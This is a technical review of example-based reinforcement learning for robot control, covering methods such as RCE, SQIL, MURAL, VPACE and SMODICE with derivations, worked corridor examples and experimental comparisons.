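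An agent's own successes also harm C less than they harm a discriminator. In G, w is 1, so the agent's transitions pull C towards 0.9/1.9 = 0.474 rather than 0, with a weight of 1.9. The examples pull it towards 1 with a weight of 0.1, and the weighted average of the two targets is 0.5.

All this requires the dataset to contain the step from state 1 to G. If the agent has never taken that step, the value of G cannot propagate back to state 1. At G, there is then no negative term to balance the success term, so the odds grow without limit. This is the same problem as the zero denominator in the dataset assumption.

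### The missing constant

The paper's appendix keeps the factor c = p_U(success) through nearly the whole derivation, but the loss in the main text and the algorithm omit it. Omitting it divides the implied reward by c and, because the Bellman equation is linear in the reward, all the odds as well. As before, a constant factor does not change the best policy.

The outputs do change. If G makes up a tenth of the dataset, c is 0.1 and the odds in the corridor become 8.1, 9 and 10, which puts C at 0.890, 0.900 and 0.909. These odds are no longer probabilities, and they shift during training because c rises as the agent spends more time in G.

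A very small c might cause problems in practice. If G makes up a thousandth of the dataset, advancing and waiting in state 0 score 0.9988 and 0.9986, a difference that a neural network could easily fail to learn.

### What the convergence proof covers

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that RCE converges in the tabular case, where the classifier stores a separate number for each state and action. The expected update sets the odds to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which makes it identical to value iteration, an algorithm already known to converge. They also prove that if C is exact, a policy that always picks the action with the highest C is at least as good as the policy for which C was computed.

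The guarantee applies to the user's intended task only if the assumption about the user's state visits holds. Otherwise the same procedure converges just as reliably to the best policy for a distorted reward. The analysis also assumes a fixed dataset and does not cover neural networks, whereas the experiments use neural networks and a growing dataset. Ordinary Q-learning has a similar gap between theory and practice. Still, RCE has a definite quantity to converge to, unlike a discriminator whose target changes with the policy.

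### C-learning, the goal-reaching precursor

The recursion first appeared in *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020), a method for reaching single goals. The paper starts from a problem with using a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If states are continuous and there is any randomness, the agent hits the goal exactly with probability zero, so the value function is zero everywhere.

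C-learning replaces the probability with a density ratio. Its classifier takes a state, an action and a second state g, and predicts whether g comes from the agent's future or is a random state from the dataset. The classifier's odds measure how much more common g is in that future than in the dataset, and can be well above zero even if the agent never reaches g exactly. Training uses the same three kinds of term as RCE. The next state is a positive example with weight 1−γ, a random state is a negative example, and the same random state is also a positive example with weight γw.

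The usual alternative was Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, which reuses old experience but changes the goal the agent was supposedly pursuing. Its results depend heavily on the share of relabelled goals that are random states. According to the C-learning analysis, the best share should be (1+γ)/2, and the best share in experiments was very close to that. When both methods used another policy's data to predict which states a new policy would visit, C-learning's error, measured as a KL divergence, was 14% lower. As a control method, C-learning matched the best earlier methods on simple tasks and clearly beat them on simulated manipulation. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later found that a simpler related method without bootstrapping tends to perform slightly better than C-learning.

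C-learning trains one policy for all goals, but example-based control needs one policy for a whole set of success states. Eysenbach and colleagues first tried to adapt C-learning to success examples, but on a pushing task the adapted version had a return of about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for RCE.

### SQIL: a reward of one for examples and zero for everything else

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) avoids a reward model in a cruder way. It stores an expert's demonstrations in the agent's memory with a reward of 1 and gives all of the agent's own experience a reward of 0. Each training batch draws half of its transitions from each source. The rest of the algorithm is soft Q-learning, which includes the maximum-entropy bonus for random actions. Because the agent replays the demonstrations from memory, it can learn that a demonstrated state is valuable without having reached it.

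Reddy and colleagues designed SQIL for demonstrations with actions, but it can run on success examples if actions are sampled from the current policy. Success examples also lack a next state, so Ablett and colleagues assume that each success state leads to itself.

The obvious worry is what happens once the agent succeeds. State G then appears in memory with a reward of 1 in the user's examples and a reward of 0 in the agent's own experience. A value function trained on squared errors settles on the average, so the effective reward is the share of copies that came from the examples:

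r(s) = q(s) / (q(s) + ρ(s))

This is the output of the best possible discriminator between the examples and the agent's experience, so SQIL gets a discriminator's reward without training one.

In the corridor, the reward in G therefore starts at 1 and falls to the discriminator's 0.55 if the agent's experience comes from a policy that always advances. In practice the decline is slower, because the agent's memory also contains old failures. States 0 and 1 still have a reward of zero, so the values remain in the ratio 0.81 : 0.90 : 1 and the best policy is the one RCE finds. But the smaller reward increases the relative weight of soft Q-learning's bonus for randomness.

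Reddy and colleagues point out that with equal sampling the effective reward cannot decay to zero. They give a lower bound of 1/(1+λ), where λ is the weight on the agent's own experience, so the bound is one half for λ = 1. The bound holds for a learner that visits the expert's states in the expert's proportions, but not for one that favours one of several success states. In the earlier problem, goal A is one step away, goal B is three steps away, and half of the examples are at each. An agent that always goes to A spends 0.90 of its time there, which lowers the reward at A to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 while the reward at B stays at 1. Heading for B now looks better, so further training pushes the agent away from the easier goal. RCE with a growing dataset behaves in much the same way, as in the navigation task with two clusters of success states.

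Reddy and colleagues report that the decay does no harm in practice if training stops once the loss has settled. Some of their settings also kept the decay small from the start. They call λ = 1 a good default, but used 0.01 for a car-racing game and 0.000001 for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game.

The Lunar Lander experiments do show where SQIL's ability comes from. The researchers started the craft in a position that the demonstrations never visited and measured the success rate:

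| Version of SQIL | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.89 |
| Own experience from a random policy | 0.47 |
| No bootstrapping (γ = 0) | 0.41 |
| No experience of its own (λ = 0) | 0.12 |

The expert scored 0.93. Rewarding only remembered states is evidently enough if the agent can learn from its own experience how to reach them.

Reddy and colleagues had not proved that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) supplied part of the missing theory by proving that a closely related method, with fixed rewards of 1 for the expert and −1 for the learner, minimises a chi-squared divergence between the expert's distribution q and an equal mixture of q and the learner's distribution d. Because the mixture always contains the expert's states, the divergence stays finite even when the learner has reached none of them. The implied reward, (q − d)/(q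 + d), is also bounded, between −1 and 1. Ablett and colleagues independently found that −1 worked better than 0 as the reward for the learner's own experience.

### How RCE performed

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks in which the agent observes positions rather than images. Five come from Meta-World and use a robot arm to open a drawer, push a puck, lift one, put the lid on a box or move an object from one bin to another. The other two use a human-like hand to open a door or hammer a nail into a board. Each task came with 200 success examples. The researchers arranged the arm examples much as in the drawer task described earlier, and took the hand examples from the last 50 time steps of human demonstrations. They used the environments' reward functions, simplified for some of the arm tasks, only to measure the results.

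The baselines, which received the same examples, were VICE, two positive-unlabelled methods, the off-policy adversarial method of Kostrikov and colleagues, versions of some of these with a frozen reward, and SQIL. All of them solved a very simple reaching task, which makes an outright programming error less likely.

RCE earned the highest return on all seven tasks. No baseline made any progress on bin picking or hammering. SQIL was the strongest baseline, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks, where it learned more slowly than RCE and ended with a lower return.

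Two details weaken the comparison. First, RCE computed its training targets partly from the classifier's output ten steps ahead, which helped it a great deal, but the SQIL baseline did not use this technique. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the loss function, and SQIL performed better than RCE in later experiments by Ablett and colleagues. Second, RCE was modified for the bin picking task. It normally trains two classifiers and uses the lower output to guard against overestimates. On this task the outputs were too low, so the researchers used the higher one, which improved performance substantially.

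Three other tasks used camera images. In two of them the arm had to reach an object whose position or size changed between episodes, and in the third it had to clear an object off the table. The researchers easily made success examples for clearing by deleting the object from the scene and putting the gripper in a random position. RCE solved both reaching tasks, while the baselines made some progress but learned more slowly. Only RCE made progress on clearing.

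### What RCE needs and what it can do without

RCE did about as well with only 100 examples for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for opening the drawer as it did with more. Replacing the examples with fresh ones during training made no difference. Changing the discount factor between 0.95 and 0.998 also made no difference, but performance was worse at 0.9 and 0.999.

Without the ten-step targets, RCE relied on the next step alone and was substantially worse at pushing and at opening the drawer. The formula is rough, however, because the ten-step part leaves out any success during the nine steps in between, so its estimate is too low for an agent that is already in a success state.

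The derivation strictly requires actions on the success examples to come from the average of all the policies that collected the dataset. Eysenbach and colleagues used the current policy instead. They compared this with training a separate network to imitate the average policy, and found that the current policy worked at least as well. They also tried giving the method extra information by labelling the starting states as failures, but this made no difference to hammering and made door opening worse.

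The most informative ablation replaced the success examples with states drawn at random from complete expert trajectories. RCE then failed, even though a trajectory contains more information about how to do the task. The corridor example may explain why, because an expert's trajectory there includes states 0 and 1, which RCE would also treat as successes. Once the agent's dataset has the same proportions, q(s)/ρ(s) is 1 everywhere, so standing still in state 0 is worth as much as being in G. RCE therefore can't replace imitation learning for a user with demonstrations, unless the user keeps only the ends of the trajectories. SQIL also did worse with whole trajectories, although it was designed for them, and Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that it may be solving a version of example-based control.

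They acknowledge two limitations. One is that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated, so one cannot read its odds as the chance of success. The missing constant would be enough to cause this, though errors are also common in bootstrapped value networks. Capping C at 0.5, as the theory with the constant implies, made no noticeable difference to performance. An agent can still act well if the predictions rank the actions correctly, but a person who wants to know whether the robot is about to fail needs accurate probabilities.

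More recent work gets better probabilities from better labels. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) trains success predictors for OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Of the bootstrapping methods it compares, a one-step version had the lowest Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* proves that one-step bootstrapping can recover its reward, the probability of eventual success, from a success-or-failure label at the end of each attempt. Learning such a reward reintroduces the intermediate model that RCE removed.

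The other limitation is that RCE, like all the baselines, failed on image versions of the seven manipulation tasks. Even on the three image tasks they report, Eysenbach and colleagues left the image-processing network at its random initial weights, because training it gave results that were no better and often worse. They suspect that bootstrapping is a poor way to learn from high-dimensional inputs, and suggest learning a compact representation of the images separately.

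## Exploration before the first success

RCE and SQIL learn a route to success by passing value backwards along steps the agent has already taken. This works in the three-state corridor because an agent that moves at random soon reaches G. But if a task takes 20 correct moves in a row, and each move is a choice between two actions, one of which sends the agent back to the start, a random sequence of 20 moves succeeds only about once in a million attempts.

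Until the agent first succeeds, every state it has visited has a true reward of zero. This is the usual difficulty with a sparse reward, which is zero almost everywhere. Success examples add some information because they show what a successful state looks like. An agent that stores a separate value for each state can't use this information, since nothing connects the successful states to the ones it has visited. A neural network can use it if states that resemble the examples also tend to be few steps away from them.

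### Rewarding states the classifier knows little about

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a maze in which the agent starts in one corner and the success examples lie in the opposite one. A classifier trained to convergence can put a sharp boundary anywhere between the two corners, so every state the agent visits may score close to zero. The usual ways of softening a classifier, such as stopping its training early, make the scores change gradually, but following them upward can lead the agent into a dead end.

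Their remedy is to compute the probability of success differently, by a rule called conditional normalised maximum likelihood. To score a state s:

1. Add s to the training data with the label "success", retrain the classifier, and note the probability p₁ that it now gives to success in s.
2. Add s with the label "failure" instead, retrain, and note the probability p₀ that it now gives to failure in s.
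3. Set the reward to p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

If the data already contains many failures like s, one extra success label can't outweigh them, so p₁ stays small. If it contains nothing like s, the classifier can fit either label, so the reward is about one half.

When the classifier has a separate parameter for each state, the reward has a simple formula. Let n₊ be the number of times s occurs among the success examples and n₋ the number of times it occurs among the agent's states. The retrained classifier's probabilities are just proportions, p₁ = (n₊+1)/(n₊+n₋+1) and p₀ = (n₋+1)/(n₊+n₋+1), so

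r(s) = (n₊ + 1) / (n₊ + n₋ + 2)

For a state that no example contains, this is 1/(n₋ + 2), which falls as the agent visits the state more often. Li and colleagues point out that this makes the method a form of count-based exploration, an older technique that gives the agent a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited.

Suppose the corridor from the earlier example also has a side room that the agent has never entered. The training data contains 100 copies of G from the user and 100 of the agent's own states, of which 90 are state 0 and 10 are state 1.

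| | State 0 | State 1 | Side room | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The agent now has a reason to leave state 0. But the side room is worth as much as any other unvisited state, including those on the way to G, so with separate parameters the agent would have to search everywhere.

A neural network makes the search more selective because it generalises from the examples. In a simulated task where an arm lifts a ball to a target, the learned reward rose smoothly towards the target position even though the robot had never raised the ball that far. In an experiment that tracked the agent's movements, it visited only about 70% of the state space by the end of training and favoured states that brought it closer to the examples. VICE, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, got stuck at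 a point close to the goal in straight-line distance.

Retraining a classifier twice for every state would be too slow, so Li and colleagues use meta-learning, which trains a network on many small problems so that it can adapt to a new one in very few steps. Each problem adds one state from the data with one of the two labels. After meta-learning, a single gradient step per label approximates full retraining well and is several orders of magnitude faster. The method performed much worse when they took the single step without meta-learning.

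MURAL was tested on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm, an ant-like body in a maze, and a robot hand that repositions an object. It learned faster than VICE and usually reached a better final result. It also did at least as well as a hand-written reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. Adding a novelty bonus to VICE did not close the gap. Another variant trained the new classifier without the success examples, so that its output measured only novelty, and added that output to an ordinary classifier's reward. This also performed poorly, so the benefit comes from combining novelty and the examples in a single classifier. None of the tasks used camera images, and for the robot hand the classifier was given only the object's position, so the part of the state that matters was chosen for it in advance.

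### Spreading visits over a chosen distribution

A user who expects to set several tasks in the same environment may prefer that the agent explore once, before any task is specified. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) also treat this exploration as matching a target distribution. Their target p\*(s) is a density written by hand rather than taken from success examples, and it is uniform unless there is reason to favour some states. For a simulated arm with a block on a table, they gave low probability to states where the block had fallen off the table or the arm was far from the block.

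The learner minimises the reverse KL divergence from its state distribution d to this target, which amounts to maximising the average of

r(s) = log p\*(s) − log d(s)

With a uniform target over the three corridor states, an agent that spends 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 of its time in them gets rewards of −0.88, 0.80 and 1.90. The reverse KL was infinite for every policy when the target contained only success states, but a target that covers the whole space avoids this.

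The reward changes whenever the policy does. If the agent spends its time in the left half of a room, the right half gives more reward, so the next policy goes right, and then the left half gives more again. Lee and colleagues observed this oscillation in a gridworld. Their solution is fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. The algorithm fits a density model to the states from all earlier policies and trains the next policy against it. The final explorer uses the whole collection of policies, picking one at random at the start of each episode. Keeping only the last policy would not work, because reinforcement learning on any fixed reward can end in a policy that always takes the same route.

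Lee and colleagues hid a goal and counted the episodes each exploration method needed to find it. Their method had a success rate 20% higher than the next best method and matched that method's success rate in a quarter of the episodes. Without averaging over past policies, it did about as well as the next best method, which rewards the agent for visiting states where its predictions are wrong. They also trained policies in simulation to turn a knob with a three-fingered hand, then ran them on the real hand. Over five training runs, these policies turned the knob further in both directions than policies from an ordinary maximum-entropy method, which randomises actions instead of spreading out visits to states.

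None of these experiments used success examples. An explorer of this kind could collect the transitions that RCE or SQIL needs, but aiming to visit all states equally becomes wasteful as the state space grows, because most arrangements of a robot and its surroundings are irrelevant to the task. Novelty bonuses have a similar weakness. Ablett and colleagues added one to SQIL and saw no improvement, and they suspect that it drew the policy away from the task.

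### Practising easier tasks first

In value-penalised auxiliary control from examples (VPACE), Ablett and colleagues direct exploration by asking the user for success examples of simpler auxiliary tasks as well as the main one. To stack one block on another, for instance, a robot has to reach a block, grasp it, lift it and eventually let go. Each of these steps is an auxiliary task with its own examples. The examples for grasping are states in which the gripper is closed around a block.

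Each task has its own policy and value function. During training, a scheduler divides each episode into equal periods, eight for the block tasks, and picks a policy to run in each. Half the time it draws policies at random, with the main task as likely as all the auxiliary ones together. Otherwise it follows one of a few hand-written sequences, such as reach, lift, main task, release. The main policy therefore often takes over when the robot is already holding a block in the air, so it can practise the end of stacking long before it can pick up a block itself.

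All the policies learn from all the data. A transition recorded while the robot practised lifting also trains the value function for stacking. This is possible because value learning does not require the data to come from the policy it evaluates. After training, the robot runs only the main policy.

The experiments use SQIL's rewards for each task, giving 1 for the user's examples and −1 for the robot's own experience. Other reward models can be used in the same scheme. VPACE eventually performed about as well with the adversarial method of Kostrikov and colleagues, but tended to take longer. With RCE, the scheduled tasks often led to far poorer results.

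### Values higher than success

Scheduling alone made learning unstable. On the simulated block tasks, performance rose and then fell as training continued, apparently because the learned values were wrong. Under SQIL's rewards, a success state that leads to itself earns the highest reward at every step, so no state can be worth more. Yet the value functions assigned higher values to some unfinished situations than to the success examples, such as when the robot had grasped both blocks at once or had nearly inserted the wrong block into a slot. The policies then steered toward those situations instead of the goal.

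If the network overestimates a state's value, bootstrapping spreads the error to the states before it, and the policy learns to move towards that state. Ablett and colleagues suspect that running several policies makes this worse, because the data then contains many unusual situations.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss of the value function:

λ · E[ max(Q(s, a) − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s, a), 0)² ]

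The average is over the robot's own experience. Q_max is the network's current mean value for the success examples, smoothed over recent batches, and Q_min is the lowest possible reward divided by 1−γ. With the paper's settings, a success state is worth at most 10 and no state can be worth less than −10. If the success examples average 10 and the network assigns 12 to holding both blocks, the excess of 2 adds a penalty of 4λ. Values within the range incur no penalty, which probably explains why λ = 1, 10 and 100 all worked equally well.

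Using the mean as a cap assumes that the success examples are about equally valuable. If some success states were much easier to hold than others, the penalty would push the values of the best ones down towards the average. Ablett and colleagues note that the examples for each of their tasks formed roughly a single cluster, so it is unclear how well the method would handle several distinct ways of succeeding.

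Two existing ways of restraining value estimates did not work as substitutes. One shrinks all values towards zero, and the other lowers the values of actions missing from the data. With either one, the robot never completed the tasks in the comparison.

### How VPACE performed

The comparison covered 19 simulated tasks and two on a real robot arm. The simulated tasks included stacking blocks, inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre of clearance, and the arm and hand tasks from the original RCE experiments. The user supplied 200 examples per task in simulation and 50 per task on the real robot. Collecting the real-robot examples for the main and auxiliary tasks together took less than a minute.

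VPACE learned all the tasks consistently, while the other methods varied widely between runs, especially on the block tasks. The real robot learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. SQIL on its own learned neither. These real tasks were fairly constrained because the gripper could move only along a line for the drawer and in a plane for the door.

Without auxiliary tasks, the penalty improved SQIL or made no difference, but it fell far short of VPACE on the hardest tasks. Auxiliary tasks without the penalty were enough for the RCE arm and hand tasks, even though value estimates for many of the hand tasks were far above the cap. On the block tasks, the robot needed both auxiliary tasks and the penalty.

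Halving the number of examples to 100 reduced performance only slightly. With only 10, performance on insertion dropped considerably. On a task where the robot has to unstack two blocks and restack them, VPACE with 10 examples still did far better than the other methods did with 200. Part of the reason VPACE can work with so few examples is that it adds random noise to them, which Ablett and colleagues found most useful when there were few. The noise is scaled to how much each measurement varies across the examples, so if a block is in the same place in every example, no noise is added to its position.

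They also tried richer feedback on unstacking and insertion. Adding 200 steps from full expert trajectories to the examples lowered peak performance, whether or not the expert's actions were included. They attribute this to the robot receiving as much reward for matching an intermediate state of the demonstration as for completing the task. RCE failed in a similar way when its examples came from whole trajectories.

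A version that received the simulator's true sparse rewards for both the main and auxiliary tasks never completed either main task. An agent trained on true sparse rewards has to succeed before its replay buffer contains any successes, whereas half of every VPACE training batch consists of success examples from the start. The value function therefore learns to assign a high value to the goal and can generalise to similar states, as SQIL does with stored demonstrations.

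Examples of success still don't specify how to succeed. On two of the original hand tasks, the learned policies got high scores by hitting a door handle without grasping it and by throwing a hammer. Ablett and colleagues replaced the controls with ones that move the hand by small amounts, which led to more skilful behaviour. The auxiliary tasks also require some work from the user, who has to choose them and collect their examples. But the same four auxiliary tasks worked for nearly all the block tasks, so the effort per task is smaller when a robot has many related tasks to learn.

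### Why SQIL overtook RCE

RCE outperformed SQIL in the original RCE study. Ablett and colleagues found that SQIL almost always outperformed RCE, even without auxiliary tasks or a value penalty. They traced most of the disagreement to how the RCE study had implemented SQIL.

That version of SQIL trained the value function with a classification loss, as RCE does, instead of SQIL's usual squared error. It also lacked the multi-step targets that had helped RCE so much. When Ablett and colleagues added those targets using the original code, its average performance became nearly identical to RCE's. Their own SQIL, which used squared error, did better than both on average.

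Their set-up also differed in using the more effective reward of −1 and, on the arm tasks, in letting the agent see the gripper position and the last three observations. The extra observations are unlikely to explain the result, because RCE did no better in its original code and environments than in theirs. Multi-step targets therefore seem to account for most of RCE's original lead over SQIL, but it is less clear why squared error gave a further advantage. RCE's targets for the agent's own transitions can never exceed those for success examples, which is the property the value penalty is meant to enforce, yet RCE still did worse.

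### Dense rewards from labelled attempts

Two methods from 2026 give the robot feedback throughout an attempt. They learn from success-or-failure labels that a person or the simulator gives to the robot's own attempts, rather than from success states supplied by the user. Both methods start from policies that already succeed sometimes, so they speed up learning after the first success more than they help the robot reach it.

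*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* sorts past attempts into successes and failures and trains a discriminator to tell their states and actions apart. With w₊ and w₋ for how often a state and action occur in each group, the reward is

r(s, a) = outcome(s) + λ · clip( log( w₊(s, a) / w₋(s, a) ) )

The outcome is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β. Like adversarial imitation, the method rewards the robot for resembling a set of good examples, but it adds each new success to that set.

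If actions always have the same effect, the extra term cannot change which policies are best. Once success has become impossible, every later state and action is one that no successful attempt contains at the same time step, so each step earns the minimum, −λβ. A successful attempt earns at least that much at every step, plus 1 for the outcome. The proof assumes exact visit counts and does not cover random environments, where a risky action that once happened to work could look better than it is.

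Under the same counting rule, a state and action that the robot has never tried also earn −λβ. MURAL instead gives unfamiliar states a reward of about one half. Success visitation matching therefore helps a robot learn quickly from known successes, but helps little when there are none. In simulation, the starting policies succeeded in between 1% and 55% of attempts on 16 kitchen tasks, and the robot collected 20 attempts before training began. At a 1% success rate, the chance that those 20 include a success is 18%.

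The method's final success rates on these tasks exceeded 80%. Policies learned faster with it than when trained on the outcome alone or with several other added rewards, including one for novelty. With one of the two training algorithms, the method either needed at most half as many steps or ended with a much higher success rate. On three more simulated tasks, moving objects into a cabinet, it reached about 90% success, while none of the alternatives improved on the starting policy.

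A real arm also succeeded more than 80% of the time at placing corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. Training on the outcome alone did not improve its performance on the first two tasks. Learning from failures also mattered. In another simulated task, the robot learned more slowly as the researchers mixed more successes into the failure group.

When the robot instead started from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations, the method only matched Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation, which did not use the outcome labels. This is probably because an untrained robot almost always fails, so both discriminators learn from nearly the same data.

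*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* bases its reward on the probability that the current attempt will succeed. A vision-language model estimates this probability from a description of the task and the five most recent observations. During training, the target for the last step of an attempt is the attempt's outcome, and the target for any earlier step is a slowly updated copy of the model's prediction for the next step. This is also bootstrapping, but it uses labelled attempts instead of success examples. In practice, failures that resemble successes get a target above zero, so the model learns from slightly more than whether each attempt succeeded.

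An alternative to bootstrapping is to label every step of an attempt with the attempt's final outcome. If an attempt fails at the last moment, the model then learns that all of its steps were worthless. On expert recordings, where the predictions should rise over time, their average correlation with time was 0.84 with bootstrapping and 0.37 with final outcomes as labels. Final outcomes gave slightly more accurate predictions at the end of attempts.

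The robot receives the estimated probability minus one. A state with a 60% chance of success therefore costs 0.4 per step, so the robot gains nothing by hovering near the goal. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, the researchers ran 6,400 attempts with each kind of reward on four groups of simulated tasks. The success-probability reward raised success rates by between 5.4 and 13.8 percentage points. The differences were largest on the group with the longest tasks:

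| Reward | Change in success rate on long tasks, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Success probability | +10.8 |
| Hand-written | +2.2 |
| Success or failure only | −1.4 |
| Robometer, a general reward model | −13.8 |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new reward, because the 6,400 attempts do not appear to include the 1,600 labelled attempts used to train the reward model. The published settings also list only one random seed, so the gaps could partly be due to chance.

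Training on a real arm alternated between collecting 50 attempts, updating the reward model and improving the policy. After two rounds, the arm picked a carrot off a moving conveyor in 42 of 50 trials, up from 32, and placed one shuttlecock on top of another in 43, up from 30. With a reward model trained only once on the same number of attempts, it succeeded in 36 and 39 trials respectively. Most of the improvement came in unfamiliar conditions. With the shuttlecock in a new position, for example, the starting policy failed all ten trials and the final one succeeded in seven.

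## Learning from a fixed dataset

A robot that keeps practising can correct its own mistakes. If its value function overestimates a certain way of tugging at the drawer handle, the robot tries it, the drawer stays shut and the estimate falls. An offline learner cannot try actions and has only the user's success examples and a dataset of recorded transitions. Offline learning suits tasks where trial and error is slow or dangerous, or where plenty of recordings already exist.

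Two parts of the earlier methods stop working when the dataset is fixed. Adversarial imitation compares the success examples with states that the current policy visits, and an offline learner cannot collect such states. Value-learning methods such as RCE choose the next action with the current policy and use a network to estimate its value. If no recording contains that action in a similar situation, the estimate is unreliable, and policy training favours actions whose values are overestimated. Ablett and colleagues had to restrain such overestimates even though their robots could practise. An offline learner cannot try these actions, so failed attempts never correct the estimates.

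The usual remedy is to keep the learner's actions close to the recorded ones. TD3-BC, a standard offline algorithm that several of the baselines below use, does this by adding a behaviour-cloning term to the policy's objective.

### SMODICE: staying close to the data

Ma and colleagues derive a similar restraint from the matching problem itself. Their method, SMODICE, follows from their picture of success examples as the visits of a teleporting expert, so it tries to minimise the reverse KL divergence between the learner's occupancy d and the target q. Since it can't sample from d, it brings in the dataset's distribution ρ:

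KL(d ‖ q) = −E_d[ log(q(s)/ρ(s)) ] + KL(d(s) ‖ ρ(s))

The last term compares states only. Replacing it with a comparison of states and actions, which is never smaller, gives an upper bound:

KL(d ‖ q) ≤ −E_d[ log(q(s)/ρ(s)) ] + KL(d(s, a) ‖ ρ(s, a))

The first term rewards the learner for visiting states that are more common in the target than in the dataset, and the second penalises it for departing from the dataset. The gap between the two sides of the bound is the average KL divergence between the learner's action choices and those in the dataset, so the bound is loose when a good policy would act very differently from the one that collected the data.

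SMODICE minimises this bound in three separate stages.

**Discriminator.** A classifier trained on success examples and dataset states, with a best possible output of c(s) = q(s)/(q(s) + ρ(s)), gives the reward

R(s) = log( q(s)/ρ(s) )

(The paper prints ρ(s) in the numerator of c(s), which would reverse the sign of the reward.)

**Value function.** The learner now has to find the occupancy with the highest reward minus penalty, among those that the dynamics allow. Attaching a Lagrange multiplier V(s) to the bookkeeping equation for each state, and solving for the occupancy, leaves a problem in V alone:

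min over V of (1−γ) E[ V(s₀) ] + log E_ρ[ exp δ(s, a) ]

where δ(s, a) = R(s) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The first average is over starting states and the second is over the dataset, so the learner needs no samples from its own policy. V takes no action as input, and the learner evaluates it only in recorded states, so the learner never has to estimate the value of an untried action.

**Weighted cloning.** The solution also gives the ratio between the best occupancy and the dataset's:

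w(s, a) = d\*(s, a)/ρ(s, a) = exp δ(s, a) / E_ρ[ exp δ ]

The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by w. Ma and colleagues train the policy only after the value function has converged, which avoids the instability of training both at once.

The corridor shows what the weights do. Suppose the recordings come from a policy that advances or waits with equal probability, and the smoothed target is 0.01 in states 0 and 1 and 0.98 in G. With γ = 0.9, the solution is:

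| Recorded step | Share of the data | Reward R(s) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in 0 | 0.09 | −2.90 | 0.08 |
| Advance from 0 | 0.09 | −2.90 | 1.09 |
| Wait in 1 | 0.07 | −2.70 | 0.07 |
| Advance from 1 | 0.07 | −2.70 | 1.19 |
| Stay in G | 0.67 | 0.38 | 1.19 |

The reward depends only on the current state, so it is the same for waiting and advancing, and only the value function distinguishes the two actions. Plain cloning would advance half the time, whereas the weighted version advances 93% of the time from state 0 and 94% from state 1. The weighted version's discounted success is 0.80, compared with 0.67 in the recordings and 0.81 for the best policy. It falls slightly short of the best policy because of the penalty for leaving the data.

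When actions have random effects, the formula for δ requires the average value of the possible next states, but a recording contains only one of them. The method approximates the average with the value of that one state. Because this value goes inside an exponential, the approximation favours actions that happened to turn out well. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the bias and report that it did not affect their results.

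### Choosing a divergence without trial runs

The exponential can also make training unstable. The bound still holds if the penalty uses any divergence at least as large as the KL, so Ma and colleagues used chi-squared for most tasks, including all those with success examples. The weights then become max(0, 1 + δ), so steps with δ below −1 get no weight.

However, SMODICE's formula contains only half the chi-squared divergence, which Yan and colleagues point out can be smaller than the KL divergence. For an event with probability 0.99 under one distribution and 0.9 under the other, the KL divergence is 0.071, the chi-squared divergence is 0.090 and half of that is 0.045. In such cases, the quantity SMODICE minimises is no longer an upper bound. When Yan and colleagues used the full chi-squared divergence, results improved substantially on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and changed little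 on three other simulated bodies.

An offline learner also can't compare divergences by running the resulting policies, so Ma and colleagues suggest watching the cloning loss instead. In their tests, the divergence whose loss jumped at the start of training performed worse. Poor behaviour tends to be more varied than good behaviour, so a policy trained to imitate the wrong recordings has more to fit.

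### SMODICE on success examples

Ma and colleagues tested SMODICE on four simulated tasks, with 300 success examples for each. In the first, a point has to move from the middle of a square to its left edge. In the second, an ant-like robot has to walk through a U-shaped maze. In the other two, which use recordings of people steering a robot arm around a kitchen, the arm has to move a kettle or open a microwave. The table gives final scores out of 100. The last column shows results for DemoDICE, a closely related method that supports only the KL divergence, adapted to use a state-only discriminator.

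| Task | What the dataset contains | SMODICE | DemoDICE, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to left edge | Equally many trips to each of the four edges | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant in maze | Successful and failed trips, plus a million random steps | 47.3 | 32.7 |
| Kettle | Kitchen recordings, each completing some of several tasks | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Microwave | The same recordings | 60.3 | 0.1 |

SMODICE also did better than the three main baselines on every task. RCE combined with TD3-BC solved every task except the microwave task, but its solutions were worse and its performance fluctuated widely during training. ORIL, the method from *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trains a discriminator and passes its output to an offline algorithm as a reward. It made no progress on most of the tasks although it used the same discriminator architecture as SMODICE, which suggests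 that how a method uses the reward matters as much as the reward itself.

Behaviour cloning, the third baseline, ignores the success examples and imitates everything in the dataset. It can still move the kettle, because many of the recordings begin with someone moving it. The dataset isn't weighted towards the microwave in this way, so a robot has to use the success examples to pick out the relevant parts. Cloning also fails on the point task, because three quarters of the trips go to the wrong edge.

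These tasks favoured the method because the researchers took the success examples from the dataset itself, so it was certain to contain both the success states and ways of reaching them. If a user supplied their own photographs instead, the robot's dataset might contain nothing that matched them.

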